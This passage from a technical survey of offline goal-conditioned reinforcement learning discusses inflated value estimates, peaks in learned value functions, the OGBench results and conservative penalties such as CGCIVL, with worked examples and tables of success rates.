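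Exact values never have such peaks. At any state other than the goal, the exact value is γ times the best expected value one step later. If the goal is reachable, this value is positive, and since γ is below 1, some state one step away must have a higher value. If the goal is unreachable, the value is 0 at the current state and at every state reachable from it, so there is no peak. The goal has the highest value, but the definition of a peak excludes it. Every peak in a learned value function is therefore an error, and researchers can find one without knowing the correct values.

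However, a peak only shows that the values are in the wrong order. Suppose cell 3 has its correct value of 0.66 and the network underestimates cell 4 at 0.60. Cell 3 is then a peak even though no value in the corridor is too high. Conversely, adding the same amount to every value inflates all of them without creating a peak.

To find out whether peaks cause failures, Bagatella and Martius trained 30 value functions per environment and recorded the trajectories of a planner that followed them. They checked each state for a peak by comparing it with random recorded states and with the next states that the dynamics model predicted for random actions. Successful trajectories generally contained fewer peaks, with a median of zero in three of the four environments and never a higher median than failed ones. The difference was largest in the maze and faded in the pushing task. These estimates are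 noisy, but the same pattern was clearer in a simpler count of how often the value failed to rise over the planner's horizon, which also happened less on successful trajectories.

### Planning past small peaks

An agent can escape a small peak by planning further ahead. Its planner samples sequences of H actions, predicts where each leads, and chooses the one whose final state has the highest value. The agent carries out the first action and plans again. In the corridor, an agent at cell 3 with H = 2 finds nothing better than staying put. With H = 3, it finds cell 6, which has a value of 0.90, and leaves.

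Bagatella and Martius prove the general version, assuming a perfect dynamics model and perfect search. A planner at a peak fails to reach the goal if H is no larger than the peak's depth. If H exceeds the depth of every peak, a planner that carries out its whole plan in a deterministic world always reaches a higher value. A policy network trained on the same values corresponds to H = 1, so any peak can trap it.

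The experiments used H = 15, or 10 in the button room, because longer plans tended to exploit errors in the dynamics model. Planning raised TD3's success from 8.3% to 69.3% in pushing and from 11.0% to 37.9% in the kitchen. These gains are weak evidence about the learned values, because a planner with the same dynamics model and a simple reward for being close enough to the goal, but no learned values, reached 73% and 43%. It reached only 3% in the maze and 10% in the button room, so long tasks do need a value function.

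MOPO shows that a penalty can look good on short tasks and bad on long ones. With planning, it was the best method in the pushing task and the kitchen, but it reached only 2.5% in both the maze and the button room, against 30.1% and 23.2% for unpenalised TD3. MOPO penalises uncertain predictions of the dynamics model rather than unfamiliar goals, so these results do not show what a penalty on goals would do.

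### Building long distances from short ones

In the maze, the errors extended far beyond 15 steps. For three goals, Bagatella and Martius compared the learned values with exact ones along the best route and found large "hills" in the learned values. Their remedy relies on the network being more accurate for nearby goals. Before the agent sets out for a goal, the method does the following:

1. It draws 1,000 recorded states (100 in the button room), favouring sparsely visited areas, and adds the current state and the goal.
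2. It links every pair of states, using the learned value V(s′, s″) as the strength of the link.
3. It removes all links below a threshold, which it sets as high as possible while still leaving a path from the current state to the goal.
4. It multiplies the values along the shortest remaining path and uses the product as the corrected value.

A value on this scale is γ^d, where d is a distance, so multiplying values adds the distances. The paper's printed formula takes the smallest product over all paths, but its text describes a shortest path, which has the largest product.

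For example, suppose γ = 0.99 and the goal is 200 steps away, which gives an exact value of 0.134. The network outputs 0.80, as if the goal were 22 steps away. Recorded states lie every ten steps along the real route, and each link between neighbouring states has a correct value of 0.904. The threshold rises to 0.904, which removes the false direct link. Multiplying the values of the twenty remaining links gives the exact value, 0.134.

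This works only if the false link is weaker than the weakest link on the real route. If the network had output 0.95 for the false link, the threshold would have risen to 0.95 and removed the real route instead, leaving a "corrected" value of 0.95. Bagatella and Martius acknowledge that on sparse datasets the pruning can miss inaccurate links, so the corrected values may repeat the network's errors. The procedure also always leaves some path, even to an impossible goal, because every pair has a link at the start and the threshold stops rising before the last path is removed. The corrected value may then be low, but the agent still follows the path towards the false link.

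The correction raised success from 30.1% to 70.5% in the maze and from 23.2% to 41.0% in the button room. Success fell slightly in pushing and the kitchen, but within the margin of error. Drawing the 1,000 states uniformly instead of favouring sparse areas sharply reduced success on the long tasks. Giving the agent the next state on the path as a subgoal, as the graph planner of 2019 did, also worked poorly. In the maze, the subgoals were so close together that the point mass slowed down to avoid overshooting them.

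A policy network can choose more than 100 actions per second, while the planners managed between 0.3 and 3, too slow for a robot that needs 30. Repairing the value network itself would take less computation, and Bagatella and Martius tried to lower the false peaks with a penalty like that of conservative Q-learning. They report that this did not work. The results were sensitive to the settings, and the values often became too pessimistic.

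### Comparing values with actual returns

Wang, Jin and Montana (2023), in *Goal-conditioned Offline Reinforcement Learning through State Space Partitioning*, measured how far learned values were from the true values. Their method, DAWOG, is a form of weighted imitation. For each goal, it sorts the states into K bands by value and gives extra weight to recorded actions that lead quickly to the next higher band. This requires two value functions, one for reaching the goal and one for reaching the next band.

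They tested both in two 16 × 16 grid worlds, with a dataset of 4,000 trajectories of 50 steps. The error of a value is

V(s, g) − the average discounted return of a policy that starts at s and pursues g.

The second term is a Monte Carlo estimate, which averages the results of actual runs instead of bootstrapping. They approximated the policy that produced the data by training another policy to imitate relabeled trajectories, then ran it for 1,000 trajectories. To cover both near and distant goals, they used ten bands and drew 1,000 goals for each possible number of bands between state and goal. This gives at most 10,000 state-goal pairs per grid, and somewhat fewer in practice because some bands were empty.

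In both grids, the errors of the next-band value function had a smaller mean and spread than those of the ordinary goal value function. The paper plots these errors but gives no numerical values. Part of the difference is expected, because a nearer target leaves less room for overestimation. With γ = 0.99, a target three steps away has a value of 0.97, so an estimate that stays below 1 can be at most 0.03 too high. For a goal 30 steps away, the value is 0.74 and the estimate can be up to 0.26 too high.

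The result also depends on the reference policy. DAWOG's value functions are supposed to describe the behaviour in the data, so a policy that imitates that behaviour is a sensible reference. For a method that learns the value of the best route, the same test could make correct values look inflated, for example when the data contain a 20-step route that the imitating policy rarely finds.

A grid of 256 cells has at most 65,280 ordered pairs of different cells, and a researcher can start a policy in any cell or compute the shortest route exactly. Large tasks usually have no exact answer to compare with. A simulator can still run a learned policy from a recorded state, but a failure may mean that the goal is impossible or that the policy is poor, so the experiment cannot give the true value for a goal that nobody knows how to reach. On a real robot, even resetting to a chosen state may be impractical.

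### What OGBench contains

Most comparisons on large tasks rely on success rates because the true values are not available. OGBench, which Park and colleagues released in October 2024, made those rates comparable across methods. It has eight environments and 85 datasets. In three of the environments, a point, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid navigates a maze, and in a fourth, an ant dribbles a ball. Three more involve a robot arm that arranges up to four cubes, operates a drawer and a window with button locks, or solves button puzzles. In the last, Powderworld, the agent draws a picture with materials such as sand and fire, which move and react after it places them.

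The maze environments come with up to three kinds of data:

- **Navigate:** a noisy expert walks to one random goal after another, so a single trajectory can cross much of the maze.
- **Stitch:** each trajectory covers at most four cells of the maze, and a test route can require joining up to eight of them.
- **Explore:** the agent changes to a new random direction every ten steps and adds a lot of noise to its actions.

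Each task has five fixed pairs of start and goal, which vary slightly from run to run. An agent trains for a million gradient steps and is tested every 100,000 steps, with 50 attempts per goal. Its score is the average success rate over the last three tests, or 750 attempts, and the published figures average eight training runs. Image-based tasks use half as many gradient steps and four training runs.

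Testing several goals can change how methods rank. In the large ant maze of D4RL, an older benchmark, the usual test has one fixed goal, and GCIQL beat quasimetric RL by 64% to 37%. OGBench uses five goals and its own dataset for a maze of the same layout, and quasimetric RL won there by 75% to 34%.

### Short trajectories and long routes

Park and colleagues provide six reference methods. These success rates are from nine of their datasets:

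| Dataset | Imitation | GCIVL | GCIQL | Quasimetric RL | Contrastive RL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, large maze, navigate | 29 | 45 | 34 | 86 | 39 | 58 |
| Point, large maze, stitch | 7 | 12 | 31 | 84 | 0 | 13 |
| Ant, large maze, navigate | 24 | 16 | 34 | 75 | 83 | 91 |
| Ant, large maze, stitch | 3 | 18 | 7 | 18 | 11 | 67 |
| Humanoid, large maze, navigate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 24 | 49 |
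| Humanoid, large maze, stitch | 6 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 28 |
| Two cubes | 1 | 36 | 40 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Drawer, window and cube | 5 | 42 | 51 | 5 | 19 | 38 |
| 3 × 3 button puzzle | 2 | 6 | 95 | 1 | 3 | 12 |

HIQL, which chooses subgoals, did best in most ant and humanoid mazes, while GCIQL did best on tasks where a robot arm manipulated objects. All six methods failed or nearly failed on some tasks. On the stitch data for the giant ant maze, for example, five scored 0% and HIQL scored 2%.

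The stitch datasets are a hard test of value estimates for cross-trajectory pairs because almost all the pairs at test time are of this kind. If no trajectory covers more than four cells, none can contain the route to a goal 15 cells away, so the values have to come from bootstrapping, the triangle inequality or the network's generalisation. In the navigate data, a single trajectory may include much of the route, so errors on cross-trajectory pairs matter less.

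Contrastive RL had the clearest drop from navigate to stitch data, from 83% to 11% in the large ant maze and from 39% to 0% in the large point maze. This is expected from its training objective, which treats a goal on another trajectory as a negative example. Quasimetric RL barely changed in the point maze but dropped from 75% to 18% with the ant. In the point maze, a state is just a position, and trajectories often pass very close to one another. The ant's state also includes its pose, so trajectories that cross on the floor may not meet in the full state space. That explanation fits the results, but the benchmark does not test it separately.

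Some of the large mazes also contain teleporters that send the agent to a random exit, one of which is a dead end. These mazes test for another kind of inflation, in which a method values an action by its luckiest outcome. Quasimetric RL's success rate in the point maze with navigate data was 86% without teleporters and 4% with them.

### Why a low score does not prove inflation

HIQL trains its value function with the same objective as GCIVL, but it did much better on the large ant maze. With navigate data, HIQL's success rate was 91% and GCIVL's was 16%. With stitch data, the rates were 67% and 18%. The main difference is that HIQL heads for nearby subgoals. GCIVL may have scored low only because a single policy could not use the weak signal for distant goals, so its scores do not show that its values were useless or inflated.

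In OGBench, Park and colleagues found that results depended more on the settings for extracting a policy than on those for learning values. They kept each method's value-learning settings the same across the benchmark, apart from the discount factor, and tuned the policy settings separately for each category of dataset. A difference in success between two methods therefore reflects both differences in their values and differences in how well their policies use them.

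The data can also cause failures. When Park and colleagues removed the noise from the scripted expert's actions in the simplest cube task, success dropped from 99% to 6%. They attribute the drop to poor coverage, since an expert that never makes mistakes visits too few states.

A low benchmark score also doesn't show whether the learned values were too high or too low. Contrastive RL probably fails on stitch data because it gives reachable goals low values. Another method could fail in the same maze because it gives a high value to a goal behind a wall and sends the ant towards the wall. Both would score close to zero, but a penalty on cross-trajectory pairs might help the second method and would make the first worse.

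OGBench includes two variants that could help to separate these causes. One replaces the full goal state with only what counts for success, such as the ant's position on the floor, so the network no longer has to learn which parts of the goal matter. The other fixes a single goal, making the task ordinary offline reinforcement learning. Running related methods on a single-goal task and its goal-conditioned version would indicate roughly how much of a failure comes from having to handle every goal at once. The OGBench paper contains no baseline scores for either variant, but Park and colleagues refer readers to a 2025 comparison of several offline methods on 50 of the single-goal tasks. Other researchers have since adopted those tasks, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) uses them for all its experiments, but mainly to compare methods for maximising ordinary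 rewards.

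## 2024 and 2025: Penalising the values of randomly drawn goals

Two research groups attributed agents' failures to inflated values and added penalties to lower those values for randomly drawn tasks or goals, rather than for a single task. The 2024 penalty still lowered only the values of unfamiliar actions, while the 2025 penalty lowered the value of the goal itself, an approach not tested in the experiments behind GOAT.

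### Unfamiliar actions, penalised for every task

*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2024) studies agents that train on recorded transitions without rewards and must then perform any task a user specifies, with no further training. Reaching a goal g is one such task, with a reward of 1 at g and 0 elsewhere.

They started from an existing method that learns two kinds of vector, F(s, a, z) and B(s). The vector z represents the task, and for a single goal g it is proportional to B(g). The product F(s, a, z)·B(s⁺) estimates how much discounted time the agent will spend in state s⁺ if it takes action a in state s and then pursues task z. The product F(s, a, z)·z estimates the value of the action for that task. Training bootstraps from the action the current policy prefers in the next state, and the data may not contain that action.

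Jeen and colleagues measured the resulting inflation on maze tasks. The smaller or poorer the dataset, the higher the predicted values, although the policies earned low returns. To counter this, they adapted the penalty of conservative Q-learning:

penalty = λ × [average of F(s, ã, z)·z − average of F(s, a, z)·z]

where a is the recorded action, ã comes from a distribution that favours actions with high current values, and the averages run over recorded states and random task vectors. A variant replaces the last z in each product with B(s⁺) for a random recorded state s⁺. It lowers the predicted time in s⁺ after an unfamiliar action, on the assumption that an action with unknown consequences probably does not lead to any given state. *Actionable Models* made a similar presumption for single goals. Fixed values of λ gave fragile results, so the method adjusts λ during training.

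In one test, they removed every leftward action from a maze dataset that still contained the steps needed to reach two goals. The agent without a penalty reached neither goal, and the agent with the value penalty reached both. The main comparison covered 17 tasks in four simulated domains. These scores are means of the middle half of the results:

| Data | No penalty | Value penalty | Time-in-state penalty |
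|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 transitions from each dataset | 99 | 148 | 136 |
| Full datasets | 256 | 267 | 271 |

On the small datasets, the value penalty did 20% better than conservative Q-learning agents trained separately for each task. On the full datasets, neither penalty lowered the average score. The benefit shrank as the data grew, probably because larger datasets were more likely to contain the policy's preferred actions. Results were weaker on D4RL recordings that cover a narrow range of behaviour. There the value penalty raised the score from about 10% to 68% of conservative Q-learning's score, and Jeen and colleagues suspect that such data need more careful tuning of λ.

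The score also depended on which tasks the penalty covered. On the small datasets, a version that drew task vectors only from recorded states scored 108, while the version that drew them from a wider distribution scored 148.

Neither penalty deals with a recorded action paired with a goal that the data never link to it. The second average in the formula even raises the values of recorded actions for every random task, including tasks that the agent cannot perform from the recorded state.

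### A dead end that looks like a shortcut

*Conservative Offline Goal-Conditioned Implicit V-Learning* (Ke, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced CGCIVL, a conservative version of GCIVL that lowers V(s, g) for random goals, using a penalty that leaves out actions. The paper's lay summary describes the work as the first to highlight the value errors that come from pairing states with goals on other trajectories. *Actionable Models* had already discussed random goals that might be unreachable, but Ke and colleagues separated connected pairs from unconnected ones more explicitly.

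They began by varying α, the share of random goals, when training GCIVL in the large point maze. (Their paper uses α for the share of in-trajectory goals, so its 0.9 is 0.1 in this notation.) On the navigate data, GCIVL did best with no random goals at all. On the stitch data, it failed with α at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Ke and colleagues blame overestimated values for unconnected pairs, and illustrate the mechanism with four states:

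```
s1 ---> s2 ---> g1
 |
 +----> s3      (no recorded step leaves s3)
```

Each step costs −1, the goal's own value is 0, and γ is 1. The value of s2 for goal g1 is correctly −1. The pair (s3, g1) is unconnected, and its value happens to start at 0. Bootstrapping then gives two targets for s1:

| Step from s1 | Value at the next state | Target for V(s1, g1) |
|---|---|---|
| to s2 | −1 | −1 + (−1) = −2 |
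| to s3 | 0, the starting value | −1 + 0 = −1 |

The maximum is −1, so s1 appears to be one step from the goal instead of two. Expectile regression with κ = 0.9 gives almost the same value, −1.1, if both steps are equally common. A policy that weights actions by advantage will also prefer the wrong step. With the temperature of 10 that OGBench uses, the step to s3 gets about 22,000 times the weight of the step to s2, before any cap.

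### How far the error can spread

Ke and colleagues generalise the example with a bound. Let ζₖ(s, g) be the absolute difference between the learned value after k rounds and the optimal value. Let δₖ(s, g) be the absolute difference between the learned value and the bootstrapping target it was supposed to match. Then

ζₖ(s, g) ≤ δₖ(s, g) + γ × (largest ζₖ₋₁(s′, g) over the possible next states s′).

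The proof splits the error into δ, the failure to match the target, and the error in the target itself. The reward is the same in the learned and the optimal target, so it cancels, and two maxima can't differ by more than the largest difference between their entries. The target's error is therefore at most γ times the largest error at the next state. With γ = 0.99, an error of 50 points at one state permits an error of 49.5 one step earlier and about 18 a hundred steps earlier.

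The bound limits the error but doesn't show that any error occurs. It also treats overestimates and underestimates the same way, although their effects differ. In the example with γ = 0.99, suppose that g1 is impossible to reach from s3, so the true value is −100. A learned value of 0 is too high by 100 and makes V(s1, g1) wrong by 0.99, while the bound is 99. If the learned value is −200, it is too low by 100 but causes no error at s1, because it doesn't change the maximum.

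An inflated value therefore does damage only where it exceeds the value of the real route. If a dead end has a value of −50 instead of −100, it looks about 69 steps from the goal. An agent whose real route is longer than that may turn into the dead end, so inflation is mostly a problem for distant goals.

### Why the value might fall without a penalty

Ke and colleagues argue that V(s3, g1) cannot be updated because no recorded path leads from s3 to g1. In the example this is true, but only because s3 has no recorded exit. Bootstrapping needs a next state, not a path to the goal. Suppose the recordings also contain a step from s3 to s4 and one from s4 back to s3. Whenever the sampler draws g1 as a random goal for s3, the target is

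−1 + γ V(s4, g1),

and the target for s4 depends on s3 in the same way. With γ = 0.99 and both values starting at 0, they are −1 after one round of updates, −1.99 after two, −9.6 after ten and −63.4 after a hundred. They approach −1 / (1 − γ) = −100, the correct value for an unreachable goal. Training with random goals therefore removes the inflation by itself in this case.

The correction fails if the recorded transitions lead to a state with no recorded transition out of it. Suppose a trajectory runs from s3 for ten steps and stops at a state whose value for g1 is stuck at 0. That final state is then valued as if it were the goal, and s3 gets a value of −9.6 for g1. In robot data, where states practically never repeat, every trajectory ends in such a state. If the learner stored a separate number for each state-goal pair, every unconnected goal would appear to be at the end of the current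 trajectory.

A network generalises across states, so its output for a final state resembles its outputs for similar states in the middle of other trajectories, where the values do fall. Generalisation can also hold a value up when a state looks similar to others that are close to the goal. Most state-goal pairs depend on generalisation, because a typical OGBench run of a million gradient steps draws about 300 million random pairs, or 0.03% of the roughly one trillion pairs in a maze dataset. Inflation that persists for states with recorded exits must therefore come from how the network generalises or from too little training.

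The paper's evidence on values is inconclusive. Ke and colleagues plot the values GCIVL learned for one goal in the giant point maze, using the stitch data. Far from the goal, the values stay around −200, the minimum at a discount of 0.995. The bottom right corner is closer to the goal than the top right corner but has about the same value. CGCIVL's values order these places better. But a value at the minimum is not inflated, and the plot shows GCIVL failing to distinguish far places from very far ones. Ke and colleagues do not compare the learned values with true distances or report values for unconnected pairs separately.

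### The penalty and the ratio that governs it

In its simplest form, the training loss is

η × [average of V(s, g) over random goals] + ½ × [average of (target − V(s, g))² over training goals]

where η sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike the penalty of conservative Q-learning, this one has no term that raises any value. Setting the derivative to zero for one pair gives

V(s, g) = target − η × p_random(g) / p_train(g | s)

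p_train(g | s) = (1 − α) p_traj(g | s) + α p_random(g)

where p_random is the probability of drawing g from the whole dataset and p_traj the probability of drawing it from later states on the same trajectory. The penalty pushes down all random goals equally hard, while the squared error holds a value near its target more firmly the more often training uses the pair.

Suppose α = 0.5, the dataset has 10,000 states, and the current state has 100 steps left on its trajectory. A random draw from the dataset picks any given goal with probability 1/10,000, while a draw from the rest of the trajectory picks each of the 100 later states with probability 1/100.

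| Pair | p_random | p_train | Ratio | Lowering at η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-trajectory | 0.0001 | 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.00505 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Cross-trajectory | 0.0001 | 0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.00005 | 2 | 0.02 |

The cross-trajectory pair gets a push about 100 times as strong, and the method doesn't have to detect that the pair is unusual. The cross-trajectory ratio is 1/α for any dataset size. With a million states, the in-trajectory ratio would fall to about 0.0002, and the contrast would be 100 times larger.

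Bootstrapping adds up the lowering from each step along the trajectory. For an unconnected pair, every later state is also unconnected from the goal, so the total lowering is 0.02 / (1 − γ), or 2 points at γ = 0.99. For a connected cross-trajectory pair whose trajectories meet after 50 steps, the total is at most 0.8 points.

If an unreachable goal has a value of −40 across a whole region, ordinary bootstrapping already lowers that value by 0.6 per update, since −1 + 0.99 × (−40) = −40.6. The penalty lowers it by only another 0.02, so it should barely matter, yet Ke and colleagues found that removing it badly hurt performance. One possible explanation is that their implementation ignores errors within a certain range when one network copies another's values, so nothing resists the penalty inside that range. The code also penalises a function of the distance instead of the distance itself,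 which changes the penalty's strength.

Ke and colleagues prove several results about the simple form:

- With a large enough η, the learned value is below the true value of the policy for every pair, with high probability.
- With a small enough η, the values of in-trajectory pairs are as accurate as one likes.
- For any η, there is an α small enough that every cross-trajectory pair has a lower value than every in-trajectory pair, by any chosen margin.

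The proof for in-trajectory pairs assumes that every state on the way to the goal has the small ratio, which holds only if the policy stays on the recorded trajectory. The separation result depends on the ratio 1/α, which grows without limit as random goals become rarer. But bootstrapping needs random goals to join trajectories. Ke and colleagues used α = 0.5 for stitching, which gives a ratio of only 2, and α = 0.1 for navigation, which gives a ratio of 10.

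The separation result is also undesirably strong. In the ten-cell maze, B and H are two steps apart but never occur on the same recording. Under the theorem, this pair would have a lower value than the three-step route from A to D, and a similar pair in a large maze would have a lower value than a recorded route of 1,000 steps.

### Keeping connected pairs out of the penalty

CGCIVL relies on the triangle inequality to limit this damage. For values, the inequality is

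V(s, g) ≥ V(s, w) + V(w, g)

for any state w. In the four-state example, suppose the steps s1→s2 and s2→g1 came from different recordings. Both are in-trajectory pairs with accurate values of −1, so V(s1, g1) cannot fall below −2, however hard the penalty pushes. To lower it further, training would have to lower the values of the single steps too, and the recordings hold those in place. For s3 and g1 there is no such chain, and the value can keep falling.

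Without the penalty, the inequality would make inflation worse. If V(s3, g1) stays at 0, the inequality requires V(s1, g1) to be at least −1 + 0 = −1, the false value from the example. A quasimetric network propagates a false shortcut as reliably as a real one, so the method must also push the distances up, as quasimetric RL does.

In the ten-cell maze, the penalty and the inequality together would have these effects for an agent at A:

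| Goal | True value | Chain in the data | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | −3.94 | A to C (−1.99), then C to J (−1.99) | can't fall below −3.98 |
| F | −4.90 | none | falls, although F is five steps away |
| Y | −100 | none | falls, correctly |

Ke and colleagues prove that, for a suitable α, every unconnected pair gets a lower value than every connected pair. In this maze, CGCIVL would then be wrong about the same 43 reachable pairs as quasimetric RL.

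Discounting also weakens the protection for connected pairs that are far apart. Trajectories in the stitch datasets have 200 steps, and at γ = 0.995 a 200-step piece has a value of about −127. Two such pieces joined together have a true value of −173, but the inequality guarantees only that the value is at least −253, which is no constraint because the minimum possible value is −200. The test routes in the giant mazes can be much longer than 400 steps. For these, the penalty can push the value of a connected pair down to that of an unreachable one.

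CGCIVL has no explicit test for unreachable pairs. It can distinguish them from reachable pairs only through the sampling ratio, which separates in-trajectory pairs from the rest, and through how well the network combines short distances into long ones.

### Two networks instead of one

Because a quasimetric network may fit the intermediate values of bootstrapping badly, Ke and colleagues split the work between an unrestricted network and a quasimetric one, built from the interval construction of Wang and Isola. Training repeats these steps:

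1. The unrestricted network updates its values by bootstrapping with expectile regression, as in GCIVL.
2. The quasimetric network learns to copy those values by ordinary regression. Most of its examples are in-trajectory pairs, with a random share of 0.2. The penalty applies to this network and lowers its values for random goals.
3. An extra squared-error term, with its own weight, pulls the unrestricted network towards the quasimetric network's values for random goals.

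The corrected values therefore return to the network used for bootstrapping and enter the next round of targets, although the penalty never acts on that network directly.

The agent learns its policies from the unrestricted network. As in HIQL, one policy picks waypoints and another tries to reach them, and both learn by advantage-weighted imitation. The weights depend on differences between the values of states for the same goal, so the penalty changes behaviour only when it lowers the values of some states more than others.

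### Results on OGBench

Ke and colleagues averaged eight training runs per dataset. These are some of the success rates in percent, with the baselines as they report them:

| Dataset | GCIVL | GCIQL | Quasimetric RL | HIQL | CGCIVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, giant maze, navigate | 0 | 0 | 68 | 46 | 80 |
| Point, large maze, stitch | 12 | 31 | 84 | 13 | 98 |
| Point, giant maze, stitch | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 81 |
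| Ant, large maze, stitch | 18 | 7 | 18 | 67 | 79 |
| Ant, giant maze, stitch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 36 |
| Humanoid, giant maze, stitch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 34 |
| One cube | 53 | 68 | 5 | 15 | 84 |
| Drawer, window and cube | 42 | 51 | 5 | 38 | 77 |
| 3 × 3 button puzzle | 6 | 95 | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| 4 × 4 button puzzle | 13 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| 4 × 6 button puzzle | 10 | 12 | 0 | 3 | 9 |

The largest gains were on stitch data, as expected from the argument about cross-trajectory pairs. Unlike quasimetric RL, CGCIVL did not collapse on manipulation tasks, which suggests that bootstrapping anchors values better there than limits on single steps do. CGCIVL trained for two million steps in the giant ant maze with stitch data and three million in the giant humanoid mazes, compared with OGBench's standard one million.

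CGCIVL fell furthest behind a baseline on the 3 × 3 puzzle, where it reached 13% and GCIQL reached 95%. The penalty probably did not cause this gap, because CGCIVL still did better than GCIVL, the method it extends. GCIQL also trains on random goals and has no protection against inflated values for unconnected pairs. Unlike GCIVL, it learns the values of actions, and it extracts a policy differently. One of those differences must matter far more in this puzzle than inflation does.

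The larger puzzles come closest to testing whether the penalty harms performance on reachable goals, since their datasets probably omit many reachable configurations. CGCIVL scored higher than GCIVL on the 4 × 4 puzzle and on the 4 × 5 puzzle, where it scored 15% against GCIVL's 7%. Their scores on the 4 × 6 puzzle were almost equal. At the chosen strength, the penalty does not seem to have stopped the agent from reaching goals that GCIVL could reach, though GCIVL could reach few.

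*Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests why joining recorded routes may help less in manipulation. Adding a search over recorded states to GCIQL raised success by at most two points on four OGBench manipulation tasks. According to the learned values, few or no recorded states lay between the start and the goal, and the test goals lay outside the main body of the data. If so, these tasks have few chains of recorded states on which to use the triangle inequality. GCIQL's 95% success on the small puzzle shows that an agent can sometimes succeed without such chains.

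### What later reruns found

Kang and colleagues examined the official CGCIVL code and found two options that change how the agent uses its values. One replaces the learned description of a waypoint with predefined features, such as its position in the maze. The other uses a single policy in place of the two-level one. Both had a large effect on some tasks, and comparing results across different choices can mislead. Kang and colleagues therefore reran CGCIVL with the settings that Ke and colleagues recommend, but with learned waypoint descriptions and two policy levels everywhere. HIQL's published results come from the same arrangement:

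| Dataset | CGCIVL, published | CGCIVL, rerun | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, medium maze, stitch | 89 | 66 | 74 |
| Point, large maze, stitch | 98 | 79 | 13 |
| Point, giant maze, stitch | 81 | 47 | 0 |
| Ant, large maze, stitch | 79 | 81 | 67 |
| Ant, giant maze, stitch | 36 | 8 | 2 |
| Humanoid, large maze, stitch | 32 | 20 | 28 |
| Humanoid, giant maze, stitch | 34 | 15 | 3 |
| One cube | 84 | 23 | 15 |
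| Drawer, window and cube | 77 | 56 | 38 |

In the giant point maze, CGCIVL scored 47% in the rerun and lost its lead over quasimetric RL, which scores 50%. It still far outscored HIQL, which got 0%, and that comparison better measures what the conservative values contribute. Most of the published success with one cube came from using a single policy. In two of the stitch mazes, CGCIVL did worse than HIQL in the rerun. Differences in training time may also explain part of the drop in the giant ant and humanoid mazes.

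In the reruns, success also fell as the mazes got larger, which fits the concern about long routes. Averaged over the three robots, CGCIVL succeeded 84% of the time in medium mazes, 66% in large ones and 35% in giant ones. HIQL's averages were 87%, 51% and 21%, so the conservative values helped in the larger mazes but did not stop the decline.

Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, ran the CGCIVL code on datasets that Ke and colleagues had left out. In the large ant maze with exploratory data, CGCIVL reached 6%, against 4% for HIQL. A graph-based planner reached 94% on the same data, so the recordings contained enough to solve the task. In mazes with teleporters, CGCIVL's success rates ranged from 28% to 53%. When the ant had to navigate from images, CGCIVL averaged 31% over six datasets, against 44% for HIQL. On one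 of these, the medium maze with stitch data, it reached 30%, against 87% for HIQL. The benefit of the penalty did not carry over to images, though the cause cannot be determined from these runs.

### Sensitivity to the settings

Ke and colleagues varied η in the giant point maze. Without the penalty (η = 0), CGCIVL performed poorly on both the navigate and the stitch data, although it still had the quasimetric network and two policy levels. They attribute this to overestimated values for unconnected pairs. This explanation is consistent with the observation that a quasimetric network spreads false shortcuts unless training also increases its distances. Too strong a penalty also hurt performance because, they say, it dominates the loss and keeps the network from fitting the true values. They tested η values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 and chose 0.01.

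The best share of random goals, α, depended on the data. In the large point maze with navigate data, CGCIVL's performance was stable for α between 0 and 0.3 and worse at 0.5. With stitch data, more random goals improved performance greatly. GCIVL had failed on the stitch data at every α, so random goals helped only in combination with the other parts of CGCIVL.

Removing the quasimetric network severely reduced success, especially on stitch data. This is consistent with the penalty also lowering the values of connected pairs when the network is absent, but the reported results are success rates, not values. Removing the two-level policy reduced success on long routes and made little difference in simpler mazes.

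These settings are harder to choose in practice than on a benchmark. Ke and colleagues picked η by running the agent in the environment with several values and comparing the results, which someone with only a fixed dataset could not do. Setting α requires knowing whether users will ask for goals that involve joining recordings. Ke and colleagues also suggest looking for a better choice of pairs to penalise, since drawing goals uniformly lowers the value of every goal the data do not link to a state, including goals that are easy to reach from it.

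## 2025: Estimating which goals can be reached

CGCIVL lowers the value of every randomly drawn goal and relies on the triangle inequality to protect the goals that recorded steps connect. A more precise remedy would estimate which goals the agent can reach and act on that estimate. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (Yang and Pajarinen, 2025) does this for offline training by giving random goals more weight the more reachable they look. *Identifying and Addressing Delusions for Target-Directed Decision-Making* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) trains a separate network to reject subgoals that a planner cannot reach. The 2025 revision is titled *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*. The agents in this work learn online, so the results apply to fixed datasets only by analogy, but the test worlds are small enough to compute the correct answer for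 every state and goal.

### What random goals do to the policy

Yang and Pajarinen object to uniformly drawn goals more for their effect on the policy than for inflated values. When the goal is random, the recorded action was usually taken to reach a different goal, but methods with an imitation term still pull the policy towards that action. The policy then copies poor actions even for goals it could reach well, which they call unnecessary conservativeness.

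In one recording of the ten-cell maze, the agent steps right from cell C to D. In another, it steps down from C to H and then goes on to J. A sampler that draws goals uniformly pairs goal J with both steps equally often. If the agent could move in any direction, a squared-error imitation term would pull its policy for J towards the average of "right" and "down", a diagonal step that appears in neither recording.

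Dropping random goals would remove these bad pairs, but bootstrapping needs random goals to join trajectories. Some earlier methods built a graph of the recorded states and searched it for reachable goals. Yang and Pajarinen consider this impractical when states have many dimensions or the dataset is large, so they estimate reachability from the Q-values instead.

### Why a random pair is not a failure

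The method trains a classifier that gives each combination of state, action and goal a score c between 0 and 1. Hindsight relabeling provides examples of goals that were certainly reached, but it can't show that a goal is unreachable, since a random goal may be reachable by a route that no single trajectory contains. *ViNG* and contrastive RL treat random pairs as negatives anyway.

Positive-unlabeled learning is a standard technique for this situation. It assumes that a share p of the random pairs are successes and that these look like the known successes. The average loss over random pairs is then a mixture:

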